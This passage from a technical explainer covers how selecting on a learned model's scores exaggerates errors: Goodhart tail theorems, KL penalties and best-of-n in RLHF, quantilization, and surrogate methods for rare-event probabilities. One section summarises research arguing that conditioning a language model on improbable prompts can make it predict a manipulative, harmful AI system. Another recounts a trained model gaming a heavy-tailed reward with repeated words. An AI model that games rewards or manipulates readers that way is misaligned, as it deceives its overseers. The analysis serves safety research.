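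Noisy inputs also scatter the predictions, which offsets some of the shrinkage. When the noise has a third of the signal's spread, the predictions average 0.9 of the true value, but their variance is 0.9 of the true variance, rather than the 0.81 that shrinkage alone would give. The estimated probability of a stress above 5 is then about 4 times too low, instead of 21 times. Shrinkage without this scatter, as in the table, is more likely to come from the penalty on large coefficients that engineers often add to prevent overfitting.

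Shrinkage can occur even when a model scores well on a standard test. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (2025) considers models that predict poverty from satellite images. Researchers use these models when household surveys are too expensive. The predictions shrink towards the overall average both for places that received aid and for places that did not, so the aid appears less effective than it was. This can happen even when the model explains a large share of the variance in places it was not trained on.

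### The direction of the error

The optimizer's curse is that when the estimate for each option is unbiased, the estimate for the chosen option is too high on average or, at best, correct. This may not hold when the estimates are biased. For example, a model that returns 0.9 of the true value picks the best option but underestimates its value if that value is positive.

Correcting for the optimizer's curse can turn an overestimate of a rare event's probability into an underestimate. Smith and Winkler's correction pulls each estimate towards the average until it is right, on average, for whichever option someone selects. For the noisy model, this means dividing every prediction by 1.09. The corrected prediction for the bracket with the highest prediction is then right on average. But the corrected predictions vary less than the true stresses, so the estimated probability of a stress above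 5 goes from 2.9 times too high to 3.2 times too low. An engineer who needs both the stress on the selected bracket and the probability of a stress above 5 cannot get the second by counting how many corrected predictions exceed 5.

The Goodhart argument therefore predicts overestimates for options chosen on unbiased scores, but it does not predict whether a rare-event probability will be too high or too low. Independent noise inflates the probability and shrinkage deflates it, and a trained model usually has some of each. Even if selection exaggerates, the true risk may be many times larger than the model's figure. For a bridge, underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it.

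### Asking for examples

An engineer who wants to see what weak brackets look like can sample brackets from a generative model and keep only the weak ones. The samples kept depend on how much probability the model assigns to the rare event and how it distributes that probability within the event.

Suppose an event has a true probability of 1 in a billion, but the model assigns it 1 in 10 million, and the excess falls on spurious examples that would never occur in reality. Then 99 per cent of the model's samples in which the event happens come from the model's error.

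Ordinary evaluation would almost certainly miss an error this small. Someone drawing samples without the condition would see one spurious example in about ten million. Language models are usually trained to minimize the average negative logarithm of the probability they assign to real data, and moving a ten-millionth of the probability onto spurious examples raises this average by about a ten-millionth of a nat. The error has almost no effect until someone conditions on the rare event, which discards nearly everything the model had right.

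A model can give a rare event too much probability and still sample it faithfully. If it makes every genuine example 100 times too likely and adds no spurious ones, the factor of 100 cancels when the model conditions on the event. The same is true if it makes every genuine example 100 times too unlikely. But if the event's true probability is 1 in a billion and the model assigns it exactly that, with nine-tenths of it on spurious examples, 90 per cent of the samples will be wrong even though the total probability is right.

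The stress models show the same separation between estimating how often brackets exceed 5 and identifying which ones do. Only about 24 per cent of the brackets that the noisy model places above 5 exceed it. Every bracket that the shrunken model places above 5 does exceed it, although that model's estimate of the probability was the worst of the three. The model whose errors cancel gives the right probability, but only about 23 per cent of the brackets it places above 5 exceed it.

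In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) used an artificial language to study whether real models put their excess probability on spurious examples. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so they trained one language model on web text and treated its output as the language to be learned. This let them compute the exact probability of every sentence. They then trained other models on a million sentences from this language and compared the models' probabilities with the true ones on 500,000 new sentences.

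The models underestimated the probability of the new sentences. Some underestimation was inevitable, because the average of ln(model probability / true probability) over sentences drawn from the true language is minus a KL divergence, which can never be positive. The more informative finding is that the error was larger for rarer sentences. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the error at first, but the improvement levelled off.

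LeBrun and colleagues looked for the missing probability by corrupting the test sentences. They randomly swapped, deleted, inserted and replaced words or parts of words, up to 30 times per sentence. After a few changes, the model overestimated the probability of the corrupted sentences. It had moved probability from rare but well-formed sentences to garbled ones. Garbled sentences were therefore over-represented among those to which the model gave the same low probability.

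This pattern makes conditioning on rare events dangerous, though the evidence has limits. The models were versions of GPT-2 and a comparable older design, all very small by current standards. LeBrun and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial language is probably less structured than a natural one. The experiment also did not condition on any particular rare event, and a condition that garbled text seldom meets would filter out most of the spurious sentences.

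### Conditions that imply strange worlds

Conditioning on something unlikely can produce bizarre samples even when the model is perfect. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) develops this concern for large language models, which it treats as predictors of the world that have learned what text the world tends to produce. A prompt then works as an observation, and the model continues with the text that would most probably follow if that observation were real.

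A user might want the model to predict the work of excellent human researchers. Hubinger and colleagues' running example is a prompt for a full solution to the AI alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. A complete solution appearing now would be very surprising, so a good predictor must consider every way such a document could come about, including as a joke or as another user's prompt. The explanation that worries them most is that a powerful AI system with harmful aims wrote the document to manipulate its readers. The model would then predict what that system would write, and its prediction could be dangerous even if the model were much less capable than that system.

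Their simplest illustration is an exceptionally good chess game. In 1990 the most likely explanation for such a game was two outstanding human players, but by 2022 it was a computer. A predictor that attributes such a game from 2022 to a computer has made no mistake.

Bayes' rule shows how improbable a condition can safely be. Let h be the probability that people produce the observation in the ordinary way. Let s be the probability, according to the model, that a harmful AI system already exists and would fake it. The share of samples that come from the harmful system is

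s / (s + h)

If s is one in a million and h is one in a billion, this share is 99.9 per cent. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that once a condition is less likely than s, we should expect the model to predict the harmful system. They reason that a sufficiently capable system could anticipate what users will condition on and arrange matching evidence, so s is roughly the probability that such a system exists. If the system would fake the evidence only one time in a hundred, the threshold is a hundred times lower.

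The floor limits several workarounds. A user could condition on events that would make advanced AI less likely, such as a disaster that destroys chip factories, but this makes the whole condition less likely and cannot rule out a system that already exists. Feeding the model's research back in as a new prompt also makes the condition less likely, because a year of research appearing overnight is more surprising than a year of research appearing in a year. Splitting the work into many short, separate requests keeps each condition more likely, but if each request independently has a probability p of producing the harmful system's output, the user should expect to get that output after roughly 1/p requests. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest asking for no more than the model can do, since a more ambitious prompt makes the condition less likely without improving the answer.

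The argument depends on how well a language model can be described as a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues find this description plausible for models that have only learned to predict text. They are less sure about models further trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. Their evidence about actual behaviour consists of a few outputs from GPT-3.5. One was an article about the future of AI that ended with a credit to "an AI writer", and they note that the model's further training might have encouraged this.

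Asking about a rare event can select for errors in the data, which is a separate problem from model error, although the arithmetic is similar. Suppose an engineer has a perfect generative model of laboratory records and asks it for records of brackets that broke at a tenth of their rated load. One record in 100,000 shows such a load because a technician misplaced a decimal point, and only one bracket in ten million is truly that weak. About 99 per cent of the samples will therefore describe sound brackets whose loads were mistyped. The model is right, because real records with that load are also mostly typing errors. By contrast, if a flawed model returned brackets with impossible dimensions, the real records would contain nothing like them.

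The two problems need different remedies. More training data or a better model would reduce the number of impossible brackets, but it would also reproduce the typing errors more faithfully. To remove those errors, the engineer has to change the question, for example by also requiring that a second technician recorded the same load. Hubinger and colleagues propose the same remedy for jokes and fiction: conditioning on further observations that would be likely only if the document were genuine. This works less well against a system that can fake those observations too.

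In practice the problems can combine, because s is itself the model's estimate of a rare event. Hubinger and colleagues note that the floor depends on the model's probabilities, which may differ from the user's. In their example, a user conditions on a nuclear war, thinking it fairly likely, but the model has learned enough about international politics to consider it extremely unlikely. The prompt could then fall below the floor without the user realising. The model's low estimate might also be wrong, and a thousandfold error in either h or s would move the floor relative to the condition by the same factor. An engineer can check a suspicious record by finding the bracket and testing it, but a user who asks about a world that never existed has no such test and may be unable to tell a correct inference about a strange world from an error in the model.

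## The case that trust depends on how the errors are distributed

Choosing the options that a learned model scores highest favors those it overestimates. This ruins the choice only if the top-ranked options owe their scores mainly to error rather than real value, which depends largely on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. On this view, an engineer should find out how the model's largest errors are distributed and select only as strongly as that distribution allows, rather than distrust every extreme prediction.

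### Light and heavy tails

Suppose a candidate's score U is its true value V plus an error X that is independent of V. The engineer keeps every candidate that scores at least t, then raises t. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove two theorems about the average true value of the candidates she keeps.

One theorem applies when errors have a light tail, meaning that the chance of an error above t + 1, divided by the chance of an error above t, tends to zero as t grows. Normal errors qualify, since an error above 7 standard deviations is about 770 times rarer than one above 6. If true values also have no upper limit, the survivors' average true value rises without limit.

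The other theorem covers subexponential errors, such as those with a power-law or lognormal distribution. When two independent errors of this kind have a very large sum, one of them usually accounts for nearly all of it. If the tail of V is sufficiently lighter than the tail of the error, the survivors' average value approaches the average of all candidates as t grows. An engineer searching for the strongest bracket then gets one that is, on average, no better than a random draw. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

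The outcomes differ because the distributions of value and error affect how candidates reach high scores. If value V and error X are both standard normal, a score of 6 made up of 3 from each is about 8,100 times as likely as one made up entirely of error, so high scorers tend to have high values. If both densities instead have heavy tails that fall off like exp(−√x), a score of 100 made up entirely of error is about 63 times as likely as one made up of 50 from each. High scores then come almost entirely from value or almost entirely from error, usually whichever has the heavier tail.

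The proof for light tails starts from an arbitrary level of value, c. A candidate with a value below c needs an error above t − c to survive. A candidate with a value above c + 1 can survive with an error of only t − c − 1. If F̄(x) is the probability that the error exceeds x, then

P(V < c | U ≥ t) / P(V > c + 1 | U ≥ t) ≤ [F̄(t − c) / F̄(t − c − 1)] × 1/P(V > c + 1)

The factor in square brackets tends to zero and the other factor doesn't depend on t, so the share of survivors worth less than c also tends to zero. This holds for any c, so the average worth of the survivors has no upper bound.

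The proof for heavy tails relies on the error's tail being nearly flat far from the centre. If the chance of an error above t falls as 1/t³, an error above 1,000 is only 0.3 per cent rarer than one above 999. An extra unit of value barely improves a candidate's chance of survival, so candidates of ordinary value survive in roughly their original proportions. The rest of the proof shows that other candidates don't affect the average in the limit. Very low values are rare to begin with. A moderately large value combined with a moderately large error is also rare, because a subexponential error is more likely to reach t by itself. A candidate whose value alone is close to t adds about t to the total, so the theorem requires V's tail to be lighter than the error's by a factor that grows faster than t.

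Exponential errors fall on the boundary, because an extra unit of value multiplies the chance of passing the threshold by the same factor, however high the threshold is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse a case in which values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the exponential error averages 0.1, the average value of the items that pass rises with the threshold to 0.90 and then stays there.

Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n with n up to 65,536. With normal errors, the chosen candidate's value rose steadily as n grew. They also tested three heavy-tailed error distributions, each with two distributions of value, and set the errors' standard deviation to half that of the values. In five of these six cases, value peaked at an n of roughly 100 to 1,000 and then declined. With a Lévy-distributed error, which has infinite variance, selection never noticeably raised value.

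### A worked example

Suppose true value and ordinary error are both standard normal, and one candidate in 1,000 also carries a gross error of +100, perhaps because someone entered its thickness in the wrong units. The scores of ordinary candidates have a standard deviation of √2, so 1.7 per cent of them exceed 3. Practically all the candidates with gross errors exceed it too. Their share of the survivors is

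0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0169) = 0.056

The ordinary survivors score 3.5 on average. On average, half of that score is value, because value and ordinary error have the same distribution. The survivors with gross errors have an average value of about zero, so the average value of all survivors is 0.944 × 1.75, or about 1.7.

| Scores kept | Share of candidates kept | Gross errors among survivors | Average value | Average value if there were no gross errors |
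|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | 8.0% | 1.3% | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Above 3 | 1.8% | 5.6% | 1.66 | 1.75 |
| Above 4 | 0.33% | 30% | 1.55 | 2.21 |
| Above 5 | 0.12% | 83% | 0.45 | 2.68 |
| Above 6 | 0.10% | 99% | 0.03 | 3.15 |

Average value peaks at about 1.72, when the threshold is near 3.4. Raising the threshold from 3 to 6 removes almost all the benefit. A random test set of 500 brackets has a 61 per cent chance of containing no gross errors.

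The error in this example technically has a light tail, because gross errors never add more than 100. The light-tailed theorem therefore applies, and average value eventually recovers. It is back to 1.75 among candidates that score above 103, all of which carry gross errors. But only about 17 candidates in a million score that high, and an engineer who sets her threshold anywhere from 6 to 95 gets almost no value. Her results depend on the shape of the error distribution over the range her search reaches, which a theorem about the limit doesn't describe.

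Kwa and colleagues make a similar allowance by treating a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it takes sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range. They need this allowance because a model with a finite set of possible inputs has a highest score, so its errors cannot be strictly heavy-tailed.

### Benign, weak and strong forms

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation between score and value among the top scorers is near zero, and strong if it is negative. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) puts more weight on what happens to the value itself and adds a benign form.

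| Form | What happens as selection strengthens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Score and value stay correlated, and average value rises to its maximum | Heavy-tailed value, light-tailed error |
| Benign | The correlation falls to zero, but average value still rises to its maximum | Normal value, normal error |
| Weak | Average value stays below some level short of its maximum | Light-tailed value, independent heavy-tailed error |
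| Strong | Average value falls to its minimum | Large errors concentrated on low values |

Under the benign form, an engineer who checks her model by testing only the top designs could wrongly conclude that its scores had become useless. In the worked example without the gross errors, the correlation between score and value is 0.71 across all candidates but only 0.20 among those scoring above 6. Those high-scoring candidates still have an average value of 3.15.

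The correlation can turn negative because of how far errors push candidates past the threshold t. A candidate of value g needs an error of at least t − g to reach the threshold. If the error follows a power law with density proportional to x^(−β), errors above x exceed it by x/(β − 2) on average. Low-value candidates need larger errors, so those that pass overshoot the threshold by more on average and score higher than better candidates. With exponential errors, the average overshoot is the same for every candidate, so the correlation is zero.

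The two papers use "strong" differently. When an independent heavy-tailed error brings average value back to where it started, El-Mhamdi and Hoang can call the result strong, because harder selection lowers value over part of the range. Majka and El-Mhamdi call it weak, because value returns to its average and falls no lower.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a limit on how selective to be. If the correlation between score and value is ρ, keeping a smaller fraction of candidates than about √(1/ρ² − 1) may do more harm than good. A correlation of 0.99 would then permit keeping the top 14 per cent, and keeping the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. This would rule out nearly every search that engineers make with learned models. But the limit comes from a case with a bounded value and a power-law error, and it doesn't hold generally, so an engineer can't decide where to stop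 from the correlation alone. In another of their examples, both value and error follow power laws and the error has the heavier tail. The suggested limit there is one candidate in 256, but selection started to do harm only at about one in 4 million.

### Why a KL penalty can fail

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns from people's ratings to score a language model's answers. Training then adjusts the language model to maximise

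E[U] − β × KL

where KL is the divergence from the original language model and β sets the size of the penalty. Developers hope that the penalty will keep the language model close to the kind of text that the reward model scores accurately.

Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail completely when scores have a heavy tail. For any heavy-tailed distribution of scores, there is another distribution with as high an average as one likes and as small a KL divergence from the original as one likes. To construct it, take all the answers that score above some high threshold t and raise their combined probability to c/t. These answers then contribute at least c to the average score. If F̄(t) is the original probability of a score above t, the KL divergence is at most about

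(c/t) × ln(1/F̄(t))

With a heavy tail, ln(1/F̄(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises.

Suppose F̄(t) is 1/t³, t is a million and c is 10. The construction raises the probability of the extreme answers from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵, which adds at least about 10 to the average score with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. If F̄(t) were exp(−t) instead, the same construction would give a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

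If true value has a light tail, its average barely improves, because a small KL divergence can move the average of a light-tailed quantity only slightly. The language model could get enormous scores while its answers were on average hardly any better than before. Unlike the theorems about thresholds, this result doesn't assume that error and value are independent.

The proof shows that such language models exist, but Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that whether training finds one depends on how the training is done. To show that it can, they trained a small language model on an artificial heavy-tailed reward for using the word "the". By the end, its answers were mostly strings of that word and scored above a billion, even though the training procedure adjusted the KL penalty to keep the divergence near a target. However, the open reward models they measured appeared to be light-tailed.

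A cap on scores would close this loophole, but it can create its own errors when true values are heavy-tailed. In the paper's example, a stock-trading system with capped rewards would have no reason to take huge gains or losses into account. A cap also doesn't repair a bad ranking. If the engineer in the worked example capped every score at 10, the candidates with gross errors would still rank first.

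### Why best-of-n avoids the runaway scores

The construction above makes some answers ten trillion times as likely as before. Best-of-n can't do this, because an answer can win only if it is among the n draws, so selection makes it at most n times as likely. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, derive a limit on how far best-of-n can raise the average score. They assume that

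P(|U| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(t/K)^θ)

for some scale K. A θ of 2 corresponds to a tail like the normal distribution's, a θ of 1 to an exponential tail, and a θ below 1 to a heavy tail. For large n, the gain in average score is then at most of order (ln n)^(1/θ). Going from a thousand draws to a million doubles ln n, which multiplies this quantity by 1.4 if θ is 2 and by 4 if θ is ½. Heavier tails therefore allow faster growth, but the score can't run away as it can under a KL penalty.

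This limit applies to the score, not directly to true value. Tails with θ below 1 can be subexponential, so very strong selection can still return average value to its starting point. The assumption also excludes power laws, whose tails are heavier than any value of θ allows.

Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in probability more heavily. The order-2 version is the logarithm of the average of p/q under the new distribution p, where q is the original. In the power-law example, it is about 18 nats, compared with 0.0003 nats for KL. Under the same assumption about tails, they prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence also limits the gain in average score.

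### Errors that depend on value

The theorems about thresholds depend on the assumption that error is independent of value, which is hard to defend outside the range of the training data. For example, if a model that scores brackets overrates thin plates that buckle, its largest errors fall on weak brackets. Errors that depend on value in this way can make the candidates that pass the threshold worse, on average, than a random candidate. Independent errors can waste the engineer's effort, but they can't have this effect, because a higher value always improves a candidate's chance of passing.

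Kwa and colleagues accept that independence seems to fail in practice, and add that the obvious ways to weaken the assumption make the light-tailed theorem false. In their counterexample, V is standard normal. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every value of V and never has a heavy tail. At high thresholds, almost all the selected cases have V between −1 and 1, because only those cases can have large errors. Kwa and colleagues state that the average V of the selected cases tends to zero as the threshold rises. It actually tends to 1, since selection still favours the highest values in that range, but the counterexample still works because the average no longer rises without limit.

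At a threshold of 6, the survivors' average value in this counterexample is about 0.4, compared with about 1.3 if every candidate had the larger error. Making the model perfectly accurate on the best candidates therefore makes selection worse here. When error is independent of value, good candidates reach the top partly because the model overrates them as much as it overrates mediocre ones.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when the distribution of a model's error depends on the true value, stronger selection can lower the average true value of the selected candidates without limit. In their example, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every true value, but its tail is heavier for worse candidates. An engineer who checked the model's bias and typical error at each true value would find nothing wrong.

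Dependence isn't always so damaging. Majka and El-Mhamdi study values and errors that are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. At high thresholds,

E[V | U > t] ≈ t × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

If value varies more than error, a + c is positive whatever the correlation between value and error, so selection stays benign. If a + c is negative, the whole score is negatively correlated with value, which ordinary testing should reveal.

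In the other example, values follow an exponential distribution, errors follow a power law, and the largest errors tend to fall on the candidates with the lowest values. The average value falls to zero, its minimum, and it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, which reverses the usual lesson about tails. The heaviness of the tail therefore matters less here than which candidates receive the large errors.

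Treating errors as independent of quality is a fair approximation when their cause has nothing to do with quality, as when someone enters a thickness in the wrong units, but a poor one when the search reaches unfamiliar designs. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that the regressional form of Goodhart's law tends to appear at lower levels of optimisation than the extremal form. Evidence of light-tailed errors is therefore most reassuring for moderate searches that stay within the training support, since a harder search may reach designs whose errors follow a different pattern.

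### When more samples start to hurt

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) estimates how many samples it takes for one kind of dependence to cause trouble. It considers problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics questions. Best-of-n with a reward model succeeds if the highest-scoring correct answer scores above the highest-scoring wrong one.

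Suppose the scores of correct answers are normal with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and those of wrong answers are normal with mean μw and standard deviation σw. Correct answers score higher on average, but wrong answers vary more. The highest of n normal draws is roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean, so the two maxima are equal when

μc + σc√(2 ln n) = μw + σw√(2 ln n)

Solving for n gives

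n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, √(2 ln n*) equals 3.33, so n* is about 260. As n increases beyond n*, the highest-scoring answer is more and more likely to be wrong, and the success rate tends to zero.

Both sets of scores have light tails, so light tails do not guarantee safety here. Errors vary more for wrong answers than for correct ones, which violates the independence assumption. If the standard deviations were equal, the higher mean of the correct answers would make the success rate tend to one.

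The formula is a rough guide to when wrong answers catch up. Yano and colleagues say it doesn't give the exact best n. It treats the number of correct answers and the number of wrong answers as if both were n. More importantly, wrong answers start gaining ground well before they catch up. If half the answers are correct and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.3, the success rate peaks at about 71 per cent around n = 15 and falls to about 64 per cent by n = 260. Yano and colleagues report closer agreement between n* and the best n in their own simulations, but this example shows that n* isn't always a safe number of samples.

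Their analysis also shows why a common test on pairs of answers can mislead. The test measures how often a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one, and if this usually happens, going from one sample to two raises the success rate. But the effect of thousands of samples depends on the upper tails of the score distributions, which the test hardly measures.

Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that doesn't require knowing which answers are correct. It fits two normal distributions to the scores so far and treats the one with the higher mean as the correct answers. If the other distribution is wider, sampling stops once the number of answers drawn is at least the estimated n*. The rule fails if the reward model scores incorrect answers higher on average.

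### Limited selection

If moderate selection helps and extreme selection harms, an engineer can stop short of the highest score. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed a way to do this for AI systems, called quantilization. The system ranks candidates by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, instead of taking the one with the highest score.

Let P(x) be the probability of drawing candidate x at random, before any selection, and Q(x) its probability under quantilization. The definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) implies that Q(x) is never more than P(x)/q. Therefore, if c(x) is the cost of using candidate x and is never negative,

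Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ P(x)c(x)

Quantilization picks at random from the top fraction q of options, as ranked by the proxy. Its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of picking at random from all the options. This bound holds for any distribution of errors, however heavy its tail and however closely the errors depend on true value.

In the worked example, one candidate in 1,000 has a gross error. If the engineer picks at random from the top 1 per cent, she gets a gross error at most one time in ten. The average value of her pick is about 1.72, close to the best that any threshold achieves. If she picks from the top 0.1 per cent, the upper bound on the error rate rises to 100 per cent, and almost all of her picks have gross errors.

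Best-of-n has a similar bound, with n in place of 1/q, so best-of-100 can multiply the expected cost by at most 100. The KL penalty gives no such bound, because the probability of rare answers can increase enormously while the KL divergence stays small.

The guarantee is only useful if random candidates are already reasonably safe. *Embedded Agency* presents quantilization as appealing because it doesn't require trusting any individual action, but raises the question of where a trusted distribution of actions would come from. If one random bracket in 20 would collapse, the bound for q = 1 per cent permits a collapse every time. A system that makes 1,000 independent choices also faces 1,000 times the expected harm of a single choice, and a small q makes each choice riskier.

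Limited selection also gives up some of the benefit of searching. The cap on probability applies to excellent candidates as well as terrible ones, so with q at 1 per cent, a one-in-a-million design has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being picked. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects limiting the amount of optimisation for a similar reason, arguing that it would restrict all of an AI system's planning and reduce performance too much. The loss is easiest to justify when gross errors are plausible and nobody can check the chosen candidate before using it.

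## The case that rare-event estimates can be corrected

Reliability engineers, who estimate how often structures and machines fail, can usually check a learned model's answer before using it. They have a detailed simulation or a test rig that gives the right answer for any input they choose, though each answer may take hours. They can therefore use the model to decide which inputs to examine and the simulation or rig to settle the doubtful cases. The model's errors then add simulation or testing time but do not necessarily make the final estimate wrong.

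Checking works well when the engineer is looking for a single good design. In the earlier example with 10,000 candidate brackets, the highest-scoring bracket was worth only 0.8, because the model made large errors on 100 unusual designs. If the engineer builds and breaks the 20 highest-scoring brackets, about 15 of them will be unusual designs, most of them badly overrated. The other five or so will almost always include the best-scoring ordinary design, which is worth about 3.8. Twenty tests therefore recover nearly all the value she lost to the model's errors. Estimating a failure probability is harder, because she can't test every bracket that might fail.

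### True runs near the boundary

The hybrid method of Li and Xiu uses its true runs on inputs that the surrogate predicts are close to the boundary between safety and failure. As before, g(x) is a bracket's strength minus its load, the bracket fails when g(x) ≤ 0, and ĝ is the surrogate.

1. Fit the surrogate ĝ to a set of true runs.
2. Choose a half-width γ for a band around zero.
3. Draw a large number of inputs from p(x) and compute ĝ for each.
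4. Count an input as a failure if ĝ(x) < −γ and as safe if ĝ(x) > γ. If ĝ(x) lies between −γ and γ, run the true system and use its answer.
5. Divide the number of failures by the number of inputs drawn.

The method is ordinary sampling of the surrogate when γ is zero and plain Monte Carlo on the true system when γ is very large. Any positive γ handles the counterexamples in which a very accurate surrogate misjudged inputs exactly on the boundary, as long as the surrogate is accurate enough to place those inputs inside the band.

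The method can misclassify an input only outside the band, and only if the surrogate is wrong there by more than γ. The error in the failure probability is therefore at most P(|g − ĝ| > γ). By Markov's inequality, this is no more than the average of |g − ĝ|ᵖ divided by γᵖ, where p is a number of at least 1 and has nothing to do with the density p(x). The error is then below a chosen tolerance ε whenever

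γ > ε^(−1/p) × (E|g − ĝ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The last factor is the surrogate's Lp error, which for p = 2 is the root-mean-square error. The guarantee holds for any surrogate whose Lp error is finite. A poor surrogate needs a wider band and more true runs, but the estimate still meets the tolerance, apart from Monte Carlo sampling error.

The number of times the engineer must run the true system depends heavily on how small the tolerance is. Suppose g has a standard deviation of 1 and the surrogate's root-mean-square error is 0.01, so that it explains 99.99 per cent of the variance. A tolerance of 1 in 10,000 requires γ = 0.01/√0.0001 = 1, and a tolerance of 1 in a million requires γ = 10. A band that reaches ten standard deviations on either side of the boundary contains practically every input, so the engineer would have to run the true system on all of them and would gain nothing from the surrogate.

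Even the first tolerance is too large if the failure probability is itself 1 in 10,000, because the engineer then needs a tolerance several times smaller. A tolerance of 1 in 100,000 requires γ = 3.2, and the band then contains 29 per cent of all inputs if g is normally distributed.

The band has to be so wide because a small average error doesn't rule out large errors on rare inputs. A surrogate that is exact on every input except one in a million, where it is wrong by 10, also has a root-mean-square error of 0.01, and the guarantee has to cover it too. If the engineer knew that the error never exceeded 0.01, a band of half-width 0.01 would be enough. For a failure probability of 1 in a million, only about 10 of 100 million random inputs would fall inside it. If she knew instead that the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 0.01, a half-width of 0.06 would keep the error in the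 estimated failure probability below 1 in 10 million and require about 60 true runs. The number of true runs saved therefore depends on the tail of the surrogate's errors, just as the value of selection does.

Li and Xiu note that their formula gives an upper limit on the band needed, and that engineers rarely know the surrogate's error. They therefore offer an iterative version. It sorts the sampled inputs by how close ĝ is to zero, runs the true system on the nearest 100, updates the estimate, and repeats with the next 100 until a batch leaves the estimate unchanged.

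In the first test, a quantity decays at a random rate, and failure means that it drops below a threshold, which happens with a probability of about 0.0036. The surrogates are polynomials, and each estimate starts from the same million random inputs.

| Degree of the polynomial | True runs before stopping | Error in the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 428,900 | 0.0057 |
| 3 | 28,700 | 0.0007 |
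| 5 | 1,000 | 0.0025 |
| 7 | 6,000 | 0.0005 |
| 9 | 600 | 0.0006 |
| 11 | 300 | 0 |

With a good surrogate, 300 runs of the true model gave the same answer as a million. With the fifth-degree polynomial, the procedure stopped after 1,000 runs while its estimate was still wrong by 70 per cent of the true value. The last batch had not changed the estimate, but there were still misclassified inputs further from the surrogate's boundary. An engineer would see only 1,000 runs and a stable estimate, which would look like success. The iterative version doesn't require knowing the surrogate's error, but it gives up the guarantee. Failure was also not very rare in any of the four test problems, where the lowest probability was 0.0036.

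Later work tries to reduce the number of true runs. Li and Stinis (2015), in *Efficient failure probability calculation through mesh refinement*, divide the input space into pieces and fit a low-degree polynomial to each, which gives a more accurate surrogate that is still quick to compute. Gaymann and colleagues keep the band but run the true system on a smaller set of points inside it rather than on every sampled input there. They fit a local surrogate to the results and repeat the process until the estimate settles. This helps when the band is wide, but it means a learned model again classifies most of the inputs near the boundary.

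### Importance sampling

Plain Monte Carlo spends nearly all its runs on brackets that hold. Importance sampling draws inputs from another distribution, q(x), in which failures are more common, and gives each input a weight that restores its original probability:

P̂ = (1/M) Σ 1[g(xᵢ) ≤ 0] × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here M is the number of draws, and q is called the proposal distribution. If q makes an input 1,000 times more common than it really is, that input counts for a thousandth as much. The estimate is right on average because q cancels:

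∫ 1[g(x) ≤ 0] (p(x)/q(x)) q(x) dx = ∫ 1[g(x) ≤ 0] p(x) dx = P

In the earlier example, stress is normally distributed and a bracket breaks when the stress exceeds five standard deviations, which happens 2.9 times in 10 million. An engineer could draw stresses from a normal distribution centred on 5 instead of 0. About half of her draws would then be failures, and she would need about 570 draws for a standard error of 10 per cent, compared with about 350 million using plain Monte Carlo.

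The ideal proposal is q*(x) = 1[g(x) ≤ 0] p(x)/P, which draws only failures, in their true proportions. Every weight then equals P, so a single draw gives the exact answer. Engineers can't use this proposal directly because it requires knowing the failure region and P, the probability they want to estimate, but a surrogate can approximate it.

Dubourg, Deheeger and Sudret (2011) do this with a Gaussian process, a model that gives each input a predicted value and a standard deviation, which is larger far from the training data. From these two numbers they compute π(x), the model's probability that input x fails. Their proposal is proportional to π(x)p(x), so it favours inputs that are both common and likely to fail. The failure probability then splits into two factors:

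P = (average of π(x) over draws from p) × (average of 1[g(x) ≤ 0]/π(x) over draws from q)

The first factor is the surrogate's estimate, which needs no true runs. The second factor corrects that estimate using true runs at inputs drawn from the proposal. If the surrogate is perfect, the second factor is 1.

Dubourg and colleagues tested the method on a simulated metal plate with eight holes, whose stiffness varies randomly from place to place. The plate fails if the stress anywhere exceeds 450 megapascals. A standard sampling method needed 25,000 simulations to estimate the failure probability at 1.7 in 100,000, with a standard error of about 15 per cent. Dubourg and colleagues used 1,000 simulations to train the surrogate and 250 to correct it, and their results table gives 1.4 in 100,000. The surrogate alone gave 2.9 in 100,000, so the correction brought the estimate closer to the sampling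 result. However, the correction factor in their text, 0.41, would reduce the surrogate's estimate to 1.2 in 100,000, which doesn't match the table.

### The missed region

Importance sampling corrects the surrogate only in regions where the proposal distribution places runs of the true model. Suppose a bracket breaks under tension if the stress is above 5 and under compression if it is below −5. The two failures are equally likely, and their combined true probability is 5.7 in 10 million. The surrogate has learned only the tension failure, and the engineer centres her proposal on 5.

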